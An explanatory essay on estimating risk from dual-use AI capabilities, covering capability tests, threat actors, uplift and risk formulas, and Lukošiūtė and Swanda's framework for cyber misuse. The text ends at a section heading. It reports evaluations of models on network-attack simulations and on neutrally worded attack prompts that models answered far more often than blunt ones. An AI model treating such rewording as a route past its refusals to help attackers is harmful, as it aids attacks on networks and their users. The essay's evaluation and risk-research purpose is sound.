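# Assessing the Risk of Dual-Use AI Capabilities: Capability, Threat Actors and Impact

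## What a capability test leaves out of a risk assessment

Risk assessment for dual-use AI estimates how much harm people may do with AI systems that also have legitimate uses. A *dual-use capability* is an ability that people can use for both harmful and legitimate purposes. For instance, software that finds security flaws can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them. Developers and government institutes test AI models for such abilities to gather *capability evidence*, which shows what a system can do or help a person do. Estimating harm also requires assessing *adoption*, the extent to which criminals, terrorists or states actually take up the capability, and *impact*, the size of the harm if they succeed. A *three-factor framework* is a risk assessment that combines capability evidence, adoption and impact.

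A test from April 2026 shows what capability evidence can establish by itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

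The "3 in 10" result is hard to convert into an amount of harm, partly because of how the test was set up. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked the defensive software that real companies often run, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had told the model to attack and given it access. AISI concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but that the result does not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Better tests can reduce that uncertainty, but even a perfect replica of a real company's network would not show how many people intend to attack such companies, how often they would try, or what a successful attack costs the victim.

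*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group SaferAI, breaks the risk from a type of attack into the number of actors who carry it out, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. A capability test bears only on the chance of success. Suppose ten groups each make one attempt a year, succeed 30% of the time and cause $100,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. If a thousand groups each made ten attempts a year, with the same success rate but $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss would be $3 billion a year, ten thousand times as much.

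### Threat actors, uplift and marginal risk

A *threat actor* is a person, group or state that might use a capability to cause harm. Actors start with very different resources, which CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Musheno, 2026) describes as rungs on a ladder: money, expertise, equipment, materials and access. A state laboratory already has most of them, while a novice has few. An AI model can provide information, code and help when something fails, but it cannot provide everything an actor needs. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply a centrifuge. The same model may therefore provide everything one actor still lacks, yet leave another far short of what it needs to cause harm.

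*Uplift* is the improvement in an actor's performance with AI over the same actor using other available tools. A model that answers a dangerous question correctly gives no uplift to someone who could have found the answer as easily in a library. Measured uplift also depends on the task tested. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, and a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect, so it does not establish that current systems give no uplift in the laboratory. It does show that uplift in writing protocols may not carry over to laboratory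 work.

Uplift is a measure of performance, not of risk. *Baseline risk* is the estimated risk when AI gives threat actors no meaningful help, and *marginal risk* is what an AI system adds to it. Criminals broke into company networks long before language models existed, so it would be a mistake to attribute all the losses from AI-assisted break-ins to AI. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) prefer marginal risk to total risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and they insist on measuring it in absolute terms. Their example is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A report that a model "doubles" some risk is therefore of little use unless the reader knows the baseline risk.

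The choice of baseline affects how much risk a new model appears to add. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI. A developer might prefer to compare its model with the world as it is, including rival models, and the added risk would then usually look small. If every developer does this, each release seems to add only a little risk, and nobody measures the total increase. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which each company takes its competitors' expected models into account and behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A baseline without AI avoids both problems, but as more attackers use AI routinely, analysts have to imagine that baseline rather than observe it.

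### Risk as a set of scenarios

The word "risk" has been hard to define for decades. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a talk to the Society for Risk Analysis, that the society, when it was new, had appointed a committee to define the term. After four years, the committee gave up and proposed that each author define the word and explain the definition. Kaplan's own definition, published in the first issue of the society's journal, has lasted.

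Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, begin by separating risk from uncertainty. An heir who does not yet know whether he will receive $1 million or $2 million is uncertain but hardly at risk, because risk also involves some possible loss or damage. They then separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger. Risk includes the likelihood that the source turns into actual loss. The ocean is a hazard; a person who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on a liner runs a small one. To analyse a risk, they argue, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

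R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. A footnote in the same paper defines hazard as the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), without the probabilities. A warning that some AI capability "could lead to" a catastrophe has the same form, since it includes a scenario and its damage but no probability.

In ordinary risk assessment, analysts first identify a hazard, such as a pipe in a nuclear plant that may break. They estimate how often such pipes break, using operating records where these exist. Then they estimate the consequences, which depend on the size of the break and the safeguards around it. They can compare the result with a limit. For example, American aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours.

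Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and prefer "probability *and* consequence". A 1-in-10 chance of 10 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both come to one expected death, yet few governments would prepare for them in the same way. To distinguish such cases, Kaplan and Garrick rank scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. For each level of damage, this gives the chance of suffering at least that much, and they plot these chances as the risk curve. The curve's mean is the expected damage, which omits information the curve contains, especially about rare disasters.

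Two other ideas in the 1981 paper apply to AI. The first answers a critic who distrusts any list of scenarios because it must leave something out. Kaplan and Garrick add a category for everything the analysts have not thought of and give it a probability too. This forces the analysts to state how likely they think a scenario they haven't listed is, which is useful when the technology is new. The second is the distinction between frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, and probability, which is a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. Analysts can use frequencies when they have thousands of pipe-years on record, but there is almost no record of AI-assisted bioterrorism. In such cases, Kaplan and Garrick write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Most of the numbers in the models of AI misuse therefore express informed belief, and readers should not take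 them for measurements.

### When harm depends on a decision

Accidents and attacks fit the same triplets, but an attack happens only if someone wants to do the harm, is able to do it, and chooses this way of doing it over the others available. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. Many people who could break into a hospital's network have no wish to. A group that wants to cause mass casualties, and could get useful help with biology from an AI model, may still choose explosives because its members know how to use them. Attackers also respond to defences, whereas a pipe corrodes regardless of where inspectors have looked. Past frequencies are therefore a weaker guide to attacks than to accidents.

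Security analysts met this problem well before AI developers did. In 2005 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, by Henry Willis and three colleagues. The Department of Homeland Security had distributed $675 million among 50 urban areas in the 2004 fiscal year, and critics complained that the shares did not match the risks. The parties to the dispute, the monograph observes, were often using the word for different things: the presence of terrorists who favoured a city, the weakness of its infrastructure, or the number of people who lived near its chemical plants. Willis and his colleagues gave each of these a definition and joined them:

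- Threat = P(attack occurs)
- Vulnerability = P(attack results in damage | attack occurs)
- Consequence = E(damage | attack occurs and results in damage)
- Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

P stands for probability, E for expected value, and the vertical bar for "given that". All the terms refer to one kind of attack on one target over a set period. In another invented example, if the yearly chance of a particular attack on a stadium were 1 in 1,000, the chance that it did damage were one half, and the average toll of a damaging attack were 200 deaths, the risk would be 0.001 × 0.5 × 200 = 0.1 expected deaths a year. The multiplication is valid in probability theory because each term is conditional on the one before it. Critics have questioned whether analysts can estimate the terms separately when attackers adapt to defences.

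The product is an expected value, so it loses the detail that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep. Willis and his colleagues cite the objection that an average misrepresents rare and extreme events. They reply that there is so little historical data on terrorism that any estimate of the extremes would depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Both the objection and the reply apply to AI misuse.

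Their account of threat matters most here. A threat exists only when the same person or organisation has both the intent and the capability to attack. But they measured threat by target and type of attack rather than by attacker, because an official dividing money among cities needs to know the likely targets more than the likely attackers. By contrast, a developer deciding whether to release a model does not know the targets, and its decision changes what particular people can do, so its analysis has to focus on the attackers.

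The formula became standard. *Danger Zone*, a Combating Terrorism Center review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, finds that the literature centres on threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Converging Risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in May 2026, applies the formula to AI and adds a second one, Threat = Intent × Capability. Threat covers actors, their intentions and their abilities; vulnerability covers weaknesses in machines, institutions and human oversight; and consequence ranges from casualties to loss of trust. AI may raise all three at once by helping attackers do more, making systems harder to understand, and leaving defenders less time to respond. FAS also considers a future in which AI systems themselves become the threat, which would make threat and vulnerability harder to separate.

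RAND's terms are probabilities and an expected loss, each with a unit. FAS calls its own formula a heuristic, not a literal equation, because threats, weaknesses and consequences influence one another. The formula is useful for seeing what an assessment has left out. In the test described at the start of this discussion, the 3 completed attacks in 10 are evidence of capability, and some evidence of how vulnerable an undefended network is. The test doesn't measure intent or consequence.

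### Why developers began with capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly made decisions without trying to estimate what a capability test leaves out. They use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A developer might test each new model for the ability to give a user working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and go ahead with a model that has this ability only under stronger protections. Developers set out these rules in policies called *frontier safety frameworks*. According to Koessler and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by June 2024. At the end of 2025, Murray and colleagues found that such frameworks still set thresholds on capabilities rather than risk. The alternative is a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that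 a decision-maker will accept. An example is a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing more than a given amount by more than a given number of percentage points.

Developers started with capability tests because they can test a model directly, but not the attackers and defences that also affect the risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release. They therefore recommend that companies use the estimates to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They also found that companies setting thresholds had mostly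 asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and had paid less attention to how likely it was to do so. That can make a threshold too strict when attackers have no access to the model or defences have improved. It can also mean that two thresholds in the same policy, such as one for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons, are unintentionally set at quite different levels of risk.

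## The framework proposed by Lukošiūtė and Swanda for cyber misuse

Researchers who test language models for hacking skills have often inferred the danger a model poses directly from what it can do. In February 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at the networking company Cisco, proposed a way to fill in the missing steps in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They start from the usual steps of risk assessment, which are identifying a hazard and estimating its frequency and consequences. A test of hacking ability addresses a chosen hazard but provides only part of the evidence about its frequency.

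Lukošiūtė and Swanda also worry that research on AI-assisted hacking may be wasted on abilities for which attackers have little use. They see a precedent in adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a computer misread them. Computer scientists have written thousands of papers on these since 2013, yet there is a striking lack of documented cases in which an attacker used the mathematically optimised kind to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

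### Frequency and impact

The assessment begins with one specific form of misuse, such as using a model to research victims or to find flaws in code. The analyst then estimates how often attackers will misuse a model in this way. That depends partly on the model's ability. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure this imperfectly, because attackers may ask for different things or build better software around the model. It also depends on four factors that affect adoption:

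- Cost reduction: criminals who want money will probably take up a tool that makes their existing operations much cheaper.
- Operation scaling: criminals and states alike will want a tool that lets them go after many victims at once, which they could not do with human operators alone.
- Accessibility: opportunists with little experience will take up tools that need little skill or money.
- Defence evasion: attackers will take up a tool if it makes them more likely, or at least no less likely, to get past existing defences.

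Three more factors determine impact:

- Threat actor profile: the harm is greater if the tool appeals to actors who are very capable and want to do a lot of damage.
- Novelty: defenders may have no protection against a kind of attack that was impossible before.
- Broadened attacker base: if less skilled people can carry out attacks that used to require experts, the authors expect more attacks and a larger typical attack.

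### The phishing example

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda find that this ability appears to meet all four adoption criteria. It saves the cost of a human writer, works at any scale, requires little skill, and may help emails get past spam filters because the writing is fluent. An analyst might therefore have expected a surge in phishing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

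The figures for 2023 show no clear rise in phishing. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* lists 298,878 complaints about phishing and spoofing, down from 321,136 in 2022 and 342,494 in 2021. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024), from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts 4,987,809 attacks in 2023, up from 4.7 million in 2022, and calls 2023 the worst year on record. But attacks peaked at 1.62 million in the first quarter and had fallen to about 1 million by the third. APWG attributes part of the fall to the closure of Freenom, which gave away domain names. Phishers had used its domains in 14% of attacks worldwide.

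Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer two explanations for the gap between the adoption criteria and these figures. One is that writing emails never held phishers back, so making it easier changed little. The Freenom episode supports this, since attacks fell when phishers lost a supply of free web addresses, even though they had as much text as they wanted. In an earlier note on the same project, *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, Lukošiūtė credits the point to Swanda, the security specialist of the two.

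The other explanation is that researchers tested the wrong skill. They measured whether models write convincing emails, but some scammers prefer unconvincing ones. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Herley argues that attackers waste effort on false positives, people they pursue who never pay. A far-fetched story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on promising victims.

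Suppose, for illustration, that an absurd email brings 100 replies and 20 of those people pay $1,000 each, while a polished one brings 10,000 replies and 50 people pay the same amount. If handling each reply takes $20 worth of the scammer's time, the absurd email earns $18,000 and the polished one loses $150,000. A test that scored models on the number of replies would therefore give the higher score to the email that loses money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that researchers could instead test whether models can write suspicious emails that draw replies mainly from the people most likely to pay.

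Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, start from the same argument by Herley but reach the opposite forecast, because they expect language models to take over the long conversations in which scammers win a victim's trust. If a model cuts the cost of handling a reply from $20 to 10 cents, the polished email in the example earns $49,000 and the absurd one just under $20,000, so the scammer no longer needs to put people off. An assessment of phishing therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst defines the misuse as writing the first email or as running the whole scam.

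Herley's argument also applies best to frauds where each reply creates work, as in the scams he describes. A phisher who sends people to a fake login page does little work per victim and so has less reason to filter them. For that kind of attack, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* gives a different reason to think researchers tested the wrong skill. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails that a model had tailored to each person almost tripled the click rate of generic ones. Because this held whether people or models had written the generic emails, the advantage came from the tailoring rather than the fluency of machine-written prose.

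Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude from the totals that few phishers had adopted language models, which is the weakest step in the example. APWG counts phishing sites, not emails, so a phisher who used a model to write 50 versions of an email leading to one site would add nothing to the count. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2024* describes a stable number of attacks per month from June 2023 to March 2024, but a 64% rise in distinct email campaigns in the first quarter of 2024, apparently because phishers were varying their subject lines to get past filters. Language models make that easier, but the count doesn't show whether phishers used them. Phishers could also have replaced human writers with models and sent the same number of emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that adoption may have been gradual. Evidence of adoption has grown since their paper. According to the *International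 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly report that attackers, some with links to states, use their models, though such reports rarely show that AI caused a trend.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the impact of machine-written phishing emails as low. Senders range from petty criminals to states, but people could already write such emails without a language model, and a beginner who uses one still lacks the infrastructure and expertise for the rest of the operation.

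### The case study of chat assistants

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then apply the framework to attackers who use an ordinary chat assistant for small tasks, such as correcting code or answering a technical question. Developers had already reported this kind of misuse, but most existing tests measured whether a model could complete a long task on its own. Other tests used requests that no real attacker would type, or had no answer key for judging whether the reply would have helped.

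Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 prompts based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real-world attack methods. Each task had two versions. The "intent" stated the malicious purpose, while the "prompt" asked for the same help in neutral terms, with the technical details a real user would give. Some prompts included a cover story, such as the user being a system administrator. The researchers marked some answers by searching for expected strings and others by running the model's script in an isolated simulation. They ran everything five times on three models from 2024 and recorded compliance (how often a model did not refuse) and accuracy (how often it answered correctly). For comparison, they measured compliance on requests from two older benchmarks, HarmBench and CyberSecEval 2.

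| Model | Compliance: HarmBench | Compliance: CyberSecEval 2 | Compliance: intents | Compliance: prompts | Accuracy: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models refused most of HarmBench's blunt requests and answered nearly all of the neutral prompts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that refusals cannot prevent this type of misuse. A model cannot tell an attacker from an administrator who asks the same question, and refusing both would make it useless to the administrator. The inference is sound, but it also implies that high compliance is poor evidence of danger, because many of the prompts are harmless when most people use them.

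The accuracy figures need more caution. Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that the prompt set is small, that string matching can mark a correct answer wrong, and that they chose techniques for which they could write detailed questions and mark the answers automatically. The set has no prompts on getting into a network, moving between machines inside it, or acquiring the resources for an attack. Lukošiūtė writes in the note that "the eval is tiny", and gives the OpenAI model as GPT-4o, where the paper has GPT-4.

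The published margins of error (1 percentage point for Claude's 55%) cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The 100 prompts are not a random sample of what attackers ask, and even if they were, the margin from sampling would be about 5 points. The study also has no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that future assessments include a comparison group.

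These scores are now out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected accuracy to rise, and by April 2026 AISI was testing models on complete simulated attacks instead of single questions, with the results described earlier. The case study is still useful for its reasoning from the scores to a verdict.

### From the scores to "moderate" risk

The authors' judgements on their two examples, factor by factor, are as follows.

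| Factor | Machine-written phishing emails | Chat assistants for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | Good at writing convincing emails | Correct on about half the questions |
| Cost reduction | Yes, by automating the writing | No significant reduction |
| Operation scaling | Maintained | Slightly faster work, no dramatic scaling |
| Accessibility | Low barrier | Moderately lower barrier, but complete novices still cannot carry out an attack |
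| Defence evasion | Possibly better | No change expected |
| Threat actor profile | From opportunists to states | Broad, including advanced hacking groups |
| Novelty | None | A new way to get help with known techniques |
| Broadened attacker base | Little | Little, because users need technical knowledge |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude from the right-hand column that chat assistants present only moderate risk. They say they would change their minds if there were a freely downloadable model with no safety training and much higher accuracy, or a tool that saved a great deal of labour by automating a ransomware gang's work after a break-in.

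Lukošiūtė and Swanda do not assign numbers to adoption or impact, or multiply the factors together. They do not define "moderate" by a number of attacks, a sum of money or a period of time, or explain how much weight each factor carries. This avoids the false precision of invented probabilities, but nobody can compare their verdict with a limit on acceptable harm or work out what it would be if accuracy rose from 50% to 90%. Later work has tried to supply numbers, including research by Murray and colleagues and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which uses networks of linked probabilities.

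Lukošiūtė and Swanda could have quantified some of their judgements from the start. In their recommendations, they cite an analysis by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which found that AI did the tasks it was capable of at about one-thirtieth of the cost of human labour. One debugging job that takes a skilled person more than two hours cost less than $2 in computing. Attackers also use chat assistants for debugging, but the case study includes no such calculation, and the statement that assistants do not cut costs much is the authors' opinion.

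The novelty factor also lowers the verdict more than it should. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, AI has so far affected cyberattacks mainly by making existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. Familiar attacks can cause larger losses simply because there are more of them.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda say that a reader who saw only the test results would have reached a different conclusion about the risk. That claim is not entirely clear, because one reader might find 90% compliance alarming while another might be reassured that half the answers were wrong.

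### Whether two assessors would agree

The US standards institute NIST warns in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* that experts may reach significantly different results on a scale such as "low, moderate, high" unless each level is very clearly defined or illustrated with examples. It recommends that assessors write down their reasons and combine the ratings with a table or another fixed rule. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give their reasons, but they don't define levels or use a fixed rule.

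Two careful assessors could easily disagree about chat assistants while following the paper's wording. Under its definition of defence evasion, attackers tend to adopt a tool that leaves them equally likely to escape detection. "No change expected" should therefore count in favour of adoption, but in the case study it appears among the reasons not to worry, so one assessor might follow the definition and the other the case study. They might also picture different users. An assessor who thinks of a beginner could reasonably rate the risk "low", because the tool fails half the time and does not get its user through an attack. One who thinks of an advanced hacking group could reasonably rate it "high", because the tool saves time for people who can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to do serious damage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)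 warns that companies may likewise seem to measure the same risk while assuming different adversaries.

Ratings made on a more precise scale suggest that such disagreements would be common. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry standard for rating software flaws. It has eight metrics, each with a written definition and a few permitted values, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users to rate common types of flaw and found that they applied several of the metrics inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* cites research that found security experts' risk ratings sometimes differ by several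 orders of magnitude.

The evidence from CVSS applies only by analogy, because it concerns software flaws rather than AI misuse. But assessors would probably not agree more often when using Lukošiūtė and Swanda's factors, which have looser definitions than the CVSS metrics and no formula. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of users considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. The seven factors can likewise be useful as a list of things to consider before treating a test score as a measure of risk.

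### Accessibility counted twice

"Accessibility" and "broadened attacker base" overlap, so an assessor who uses both may count the same beginners twice. Accessibility raises frequency because beginners will adopt an easy tool. A broadened attacker base raises impact because an easy tool lets beginners attack, but its definition also mentions an increase in the frequency of attacks.

Suppose 100 skilled groups each make one successful attack a year and do $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. An easy-to-use tool then brings in 400 beginners, who each make one successful attack a year and do $100,000 of damage. The total rises to $140 million. There are five times as many attacks, but the average damage per attack falls to $280,000. An assessor who multiplied frequency by five and also raised the impact per attack, because the attacker base had broadened, would overestimate the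 total at more than $500 million.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda do not multiply, so their verdict contains no error of this size, but they count one fact twice. Chat assistants require technical knowledge, which lowers frequency by limiting accessibility and lowers impact by limiting the attacker base. This makes the verdict of "moderate" look better supported than it is.

The two factors differ in the phishing example, where a beginner can easily get a model to write an email but still cannot run a phishing operation. An assessor could ask separately whether beginners can use the tool and whether they can complete an attack with it. But both answers affect the number of successful attacks, so both belong under frequency. Under impact, the assessor should record only how newcomers change the damage each attack does. For example, newcomers may want to destroy data where established criminals want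 a ransom.

### The objection that nobody can predict threats

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss an objection to the whole approach, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening. A change in technology or circumstances can suddenly make an impractical attack worth trying, and a framework may leave out the consideration that turns out to matter. On this view, researchers should test a wide range of abilities and treat the results as an early warning of which risks are likely to arrive first.

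Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that such frameworks are incomplete and say that they have probably missed many crucial factors. But they reply that researchers cannot work on everything, especially if they want to build defences, so they need some way to choose. They add that the objection concerns how to match research to real-world risk and does not show that researchers should stop trying.

This is a good answer where the work is expensive. It is a less convincing defence of another of their recommendations, that researchers assess the risk before building a test. If an analyst wrongly decided that attackers had no use for an ability, it would go untested, so no result could reveal the mistake. Someone who took the flat phishing totals of 2023 as proof that phishers did not need language models might not have tested phishing at all, including the personalised emails that later proved much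 more effective.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also recommends starting from threat models and testing the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker. Its worked example, which concerns insiders, gives low priority to skill at scouting a target from outside because an insider already knows the target. That is sensible for insiders, but the resulting tests would miss a model that had become very good at helping outsiders. A laboratory could run broad tests alongside this kind of selection. Running 100 automatically marked questions on each new model takes little effort, so the laboratory could keep such tests as its early warning and use the seven factors to decide which abilities justify a trial with human participants.

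## Measuring capability: from test scores to help for an attacker

To use a test score in a risk estimate, an analyst has to turn it into a change in an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a criminal group completes one stage of an attack 25% of the time with its existing tools, and 35% of the time when it also uses an AI model. Researchers express such a change as a gain of 10 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.4 (35 divided by 25), or an odds ratio of about 1.6 (the odds of success rise from 25:75 to 35:65). An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but much larger when success is common. An odds ratio of 2 means a rise from 5% to almost 10%, but from 50% to only 67%. So the 4.7-fold odds in the protocol-writing study that CSIS cites do not mean that 4.7 times as many novices succeeded with AI.

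A benchmark score contains neither the 25% nor the 35%. Analysts have to infer both, and the inference can fail in several places.

### Where the inference can fail

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, by giving it suitable instructions, tools and time. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues allowed a model 30 commands for each hacking challenge. The model often failed because of simple syntax errors, and software that caught them might have raised its score. To guard against underestimating the model in this way, they ran the tests with two different sets of supporting software. Tests can also overstate what a model would do for most criminals, since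 a professional tester may get more out of it than they would.

Test tasks are usually proxies for what attackers do. Most hacking tests are "capture the flag" (CTF) challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. They are popular because a computer can mark them, but they leave out much of the disorder of real networks. Biology tests have the same problem. According to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher on a laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew at the time whether a novice could use the model's knowledge to do laboratory work.

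A test can also become saturated, which means that models score close to its maximum. If two models both score 98%, one may be capable of much longer and harder attacks than the other, but the test has no tasks difficult enough to show it. The score then sets only a lower limit on a model's ability.

Finally, many tests, like Lukošiūtė and Swanda's, have no comparison group working with existing tools, so they do not measure uplift.

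### Finding the stages that cost attackers most

Rodriguez and colleagues address the problem of proxies by choosing tests to match real attacks. They analysed a Google Threat Intelligence Group catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. From these they chose seven representative types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two ways of exploiting flaws in websites, and attacks through previously unknown software flaws. They compare this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. If AI reduces the resources these attacks require, attackers can do more with what they have.

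They divide each attack into seven phases and look for bottlenecks, the phases that require the most from the attacker. To check their choices, they had ten security experts at Google estimate how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it required at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

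| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious tool | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final objective | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the compromised system | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The shares show why a high score on one kind of test may matter little. If AI halved the cost of preparing the tool, an attack with these average shares would become 18% cheaper. If AI made installation free, the attack would become only 3% cheaper.

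These averages depend heavily on a few cases. Without SolarWinds, an espionage campaign uncovered in 2020, the average cost of the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The results also depend on using a Google specialist as the standard attacker. A beginner may be unable to complete a phase that takes the specialist two days, which makes that phase a bottleneck for the beginner whatever its share of the total cost. An assessment of novices would therefore need its own list of bottlenecks.

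Rodriguez and colleagues then selected 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills needed in the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model at the time, solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% of those on developing malware, 11% of those on gathering information and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but that developers had done too little testing of evasion and of the ability to stay inside a network unnoticed. The scores are now old, and the conclusion about neglected skills has more lasting value than the one about the model.

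The final step of their method is a "cost differential score", a measure of how far a model could cut the cost of attacks. They published solve rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings, but no numerical score. A model that solves 40% of challenges does not necessarily cut the cost of a phase by 40%, because people also spend time trying the model and checking its answers. Suppose each task takes a person ten days, and trying the model and checking its answer takes one day. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, the expected time per task is 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 days, a saving of 30%. If trying and checking took four days, the model would save no time. To estimate the saving, a researcher has to measure the time people spend working with the model as well as its success rate.

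### Reducing many results to one capability level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simpler way to summarise such results. Irregular is the security company that supplied the 50 challenges, under the name Pattern Labs. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each several times and calculate the success rate at each level. They plot the rates as a curve, which usually falls as the tasks get harder. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

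In the Gemini results, for example, the model solved both of the simplest challenges (100%), 4 of 8 easy ones (50%), 4 of 28 medium ones (14%) and 1 of 12 hard ones (8%). Its capability level lies between medium and hard with a cut-off of 10%, and is "easy" with a cut-off of 50%. If the model had solved one more hard challenge, its success rate on hard challenges would have been 17%, so it would have stayed above 10% at every difficulty. One task can therefore change the level when there are few tasks at each difficulty.

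How cautious a 10% cut-off is depends on why the model fails. If each attempt at a task has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, repeated attempts don't help. And an attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders may get no second attempt. Testers can distinguish the first two cases by reporting results for repeated runs of each task, but they need a description of the target to tell whether a failure would alert the defenders.

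Irregular's assessment combines an AI model's capability level with a threat model, which lists the combinations of capabilities that would be enough for a particular attack. The AI model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one combination. For fully autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, for instance, skill at writing deceptive emails doesn't matter by itself, but it does in a model that can also exploit weaknesses and move through a network. A high score in one skill therefore can't make up for a low score in another that the attack requires. But the result is only a yes or no, with no estimate of how often an attacker using the model would succeed.

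### Asking experts what a benchmark score is worth

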